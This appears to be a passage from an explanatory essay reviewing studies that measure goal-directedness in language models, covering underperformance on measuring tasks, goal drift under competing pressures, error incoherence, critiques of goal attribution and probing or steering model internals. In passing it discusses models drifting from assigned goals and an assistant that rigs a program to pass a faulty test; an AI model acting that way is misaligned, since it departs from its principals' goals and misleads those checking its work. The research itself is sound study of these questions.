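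Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. On the two tasks that required measuring, most models clearly fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that it was unclear whether they fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking more.

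Ranking the models by goal-directedness gave different results from ranking them by performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a requested tower almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the tower, so their goal-directedness was lower. The order of the models was roughly the same across the four tasks. In a test, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level that its measuring ability allowed.

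The prompt states the goal, so nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The estimate of ability is the weak point, because Everitt and colleagues have to assume that a model puts at least as much effort into the small task as into the large one. If the model in our example had also measured carelessly when estimating a single block, the simulation might have predicted towers of 16.9 centimetres. The model's score would then have been 1, even though it made less than its full effort on both tasks.

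We also can't tell from a low score what the model was doing instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. Such a model might be pursuing its training objective when it measures the blocks too few times. We would need to name brevity as a rival goal and test for it, for example by letting the model take extra measurements without writing more text.

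All eight models are now several generations old. Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because they often invented the environment's replies. The models of 2026 may therefore not neglect their measurements in the same way.

A model may also start with the assigned goal and lose it later. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their initial instructions and then pressured them with competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) in the hardest setting. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer. A score from a short test may therefore not hold for a long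 task.

### Consistent and inconsistent failures

When a system misses its target, it may be reliably reaching some other outcome or producing a different outcome each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the balance between the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting its error:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Hägele and colleagues define a model's error-incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its results vary but their average is on target.

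In the programming tasks, for example, the target is to pass every automated test. Suppose there are two tests, and a model passes each in half of its attempts. The error on each test is ½, made up of ¼ bias² and ¼ variance, so error-incoherence is 0.5. Another model always passes the first test and never passes the second. It fails equally often overall, but its error-incoherence is 0, which suggests that its failures are systematic.

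Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice questions about safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. These questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Errors were still more incoherent in the longer attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

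The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though the results were very noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased, as if the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

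Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support the claim that long reasoning makes errors less consistent, but the inference from inconsistent errors to a conclusion about goals is harder to defend.

A model can show bias without having a wrong goal. If it has learned a false fact, it will give the same wrong answer every time while trying to answer correctly. A wrong goal can also produce variance. The CoinRun agent in the 2023 replication collected the coin in 59% of the test levels. If we treat the coin's position as random variation within a single task, the bias² is 0.41², or 0.17, and the variance is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.24. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.59, and most of the agent's error looks like inconsistency. Yet the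 agent headed right every time, and its behaviour was inconsistent only in whether it collected the coin.

The arithmetic also makes rare failures look incoherent. On a single test that a model passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence is p. If a model breaks a rule in one run out of 100, error-incoherence is 0.99, even if the model broke the rule to pursue a goal of its own. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging E answers from o4-mini divides the variance by E without changing the bias. If bias² and variance start equal, averaging 32 answers lowers error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.03, although the model is the same.

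Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that the target matters. They split bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the training objective's departure from what the developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would come to dominate where objectives are badly specified, because more capable models would make fewer errors of other kinds. The assistant that rigs a program to pass a faulty test would be an example, since a more capable assistant would rig it more reliably. They also say bias is hard to define for open-ended tasks, which have no agreed target. For open-ended questions about safety, they could measure only how much the answers varied.

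### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these scores could measure an objective property of a system. We can always add another detail to the description of a goal, and they argue that it is very hard in general to tell whether a system pursues the goal with that detail or without it. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or to claim it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

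They say that tests of behaviour and tests of a model's internal states both assume that we can list the possible goals and specify them well enough to test. On their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system and doesn't reveal a goal inside it. Several descriptions may be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context.

An example of this problem comes from CliffWorld, where MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarded area from one square to four and calculated an optimal policy. The policy always led to the nearest rewarded squares. The actual reward scored 18.9, but the best-fitting utility function, which favoured only the nearest squares, scored 35.4. The narrower goal scored higher because fewer policies would achieve it, even though the researchers had calculated the policy for the broader one.

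Nearer goals have a similar advantage. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a nearer outcome accounts for the whole connection between a decision and a distant outcome, the best score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as the best score for the distant one. A system directed at next week's events will therefore seem at least as directed at tomorrow's. For Dretske's magnetic bacteria, if swimming affects survival only through where the cell ends up, some goal about position will score at least as well as survival.

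But we can state which goals we are comparing, then look for a situation where they predict different behaviour. In CliffWorld, we could block the nearest rewarded squares. An agent with the broader goal should then go to another rewarded square, whereas an agent whose goal is only the nearest squares has no reason to. We can also replace the mouse's cheese with a different piece. If the mouse still goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, "any cheese" scores 0.19 again, while "that piece of cheese" scores 0 because it gives the mouse no reason to prefer either side.

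This doesn't settle every detail. The mouse may want cheese only until next Tuesday, which no experiment this week would show. But we only need to distinguish between goals that predict different behaviour in the situations we care about. Someone who wants to keep the mouse out of the larder tonight doesn't have to know what it will want on Tuesday. The objection does count against reporting that a system "is goal-directed" and giving a score without stating the goal, the alternatives and the situations tested. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply. They don't consider the measures fundamentally misguided, but ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings.

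They also present cases in which every action leads to the same result, such as a mouse that searches for cheese where there is none, or one that will fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Random movement is then as good as any other strategy. MacDermott and colleagues' score is 0 in such cases, because a system can't be directed at an outcome it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is less of a problem if we read the score as an amount of evidence, since the mouse's behaviour can't provide any evidence about what it wants when nothing it does affects the result.

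Their example of two mice is more troublesome. Suppose both want the same cheese, and the first sees the second move away from it. The second may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. To say what either mouse should do, we have to model what each believes about the other's beliefs, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. Naming the goal in advance doesn't help, because the difficulty is in working out what behavior the goal implies. The same difficulty could arise whenever AI agents compete or cooperate.

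### Changing the goal inside the model

Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about looking for goals inside a system. Different mechanisms can serve the same goal, and a mouse may search for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the weights don't directly encode goals, but they admit that the classifier may have been unsuited to the problem, and the result may apply only to their kind of classifier and network.

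Looking inside a system can be useful even if it doesn't reveal a goal, because a system with the goal of reaching a place may go the wrong way if it is mistaken about where it is. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, as it moved through grids towards a marked square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, but adding a useless key did affect it. When there was no door to unlock, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, perhaps from descriptions of games.

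They then trained a small network, called a probe, to decode what was in each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time. They also checked whether each wrong move would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. On average, 42% to 74% of the wrong moves would have been, depending on the size of the grid.

This is a better way to attribute a mistaken belief than inventing whatever belief makes the behaviour look sensible. Arghal and colleagues trained the probe to predict the contents of squares, not the model's moves, so the decoded map doesn't depend on the mistakes it is used to explain. But some moves would fit the map by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid. The moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map in most conditions, so the probe probably missed some of the model's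 information about the grid. Arghal and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether the decoded information causes the moves.

Researchers can test whether a model's internal activity causes a behaviour by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a test in which it did not. Researchers could use a model's activity during reasoning to predict fairly well how firmly it had settled on an action. They then pushed the activity in a direction associated with a chosen action. The model switched to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as when they pushed the activity by the same amount in a random direction.

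The researchers also skipped parts of the network, which changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases. This larger number isn't evidence that those parts hold a goal, because the researchers hadn't specified in advance which action this should produce, and damaging a network can change its output in many ways. The failure to steer the model isn't conclusive either, because the researchers tried only certain layers and directions. They also had no direction already known to steer this model that they could use to check their method.

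*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a more specific intervention on attention heads, components of a language model that look for relevant information earlier in the text and pass it on. The researchers copy a head's activity from one run of a model into another to locate "goal heads" and steer the second run towards a chosen sub-goal. They can replace what the head looks for, what it finds or what it passes on.

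Suppose a model is about to fetch a key in one run and open a window in another. If copying a head's activity from the first run into the second makes the model fetch the key, and copying it from an unrelated run doesn't, this is good evidence that the head helps select the sub-goal.
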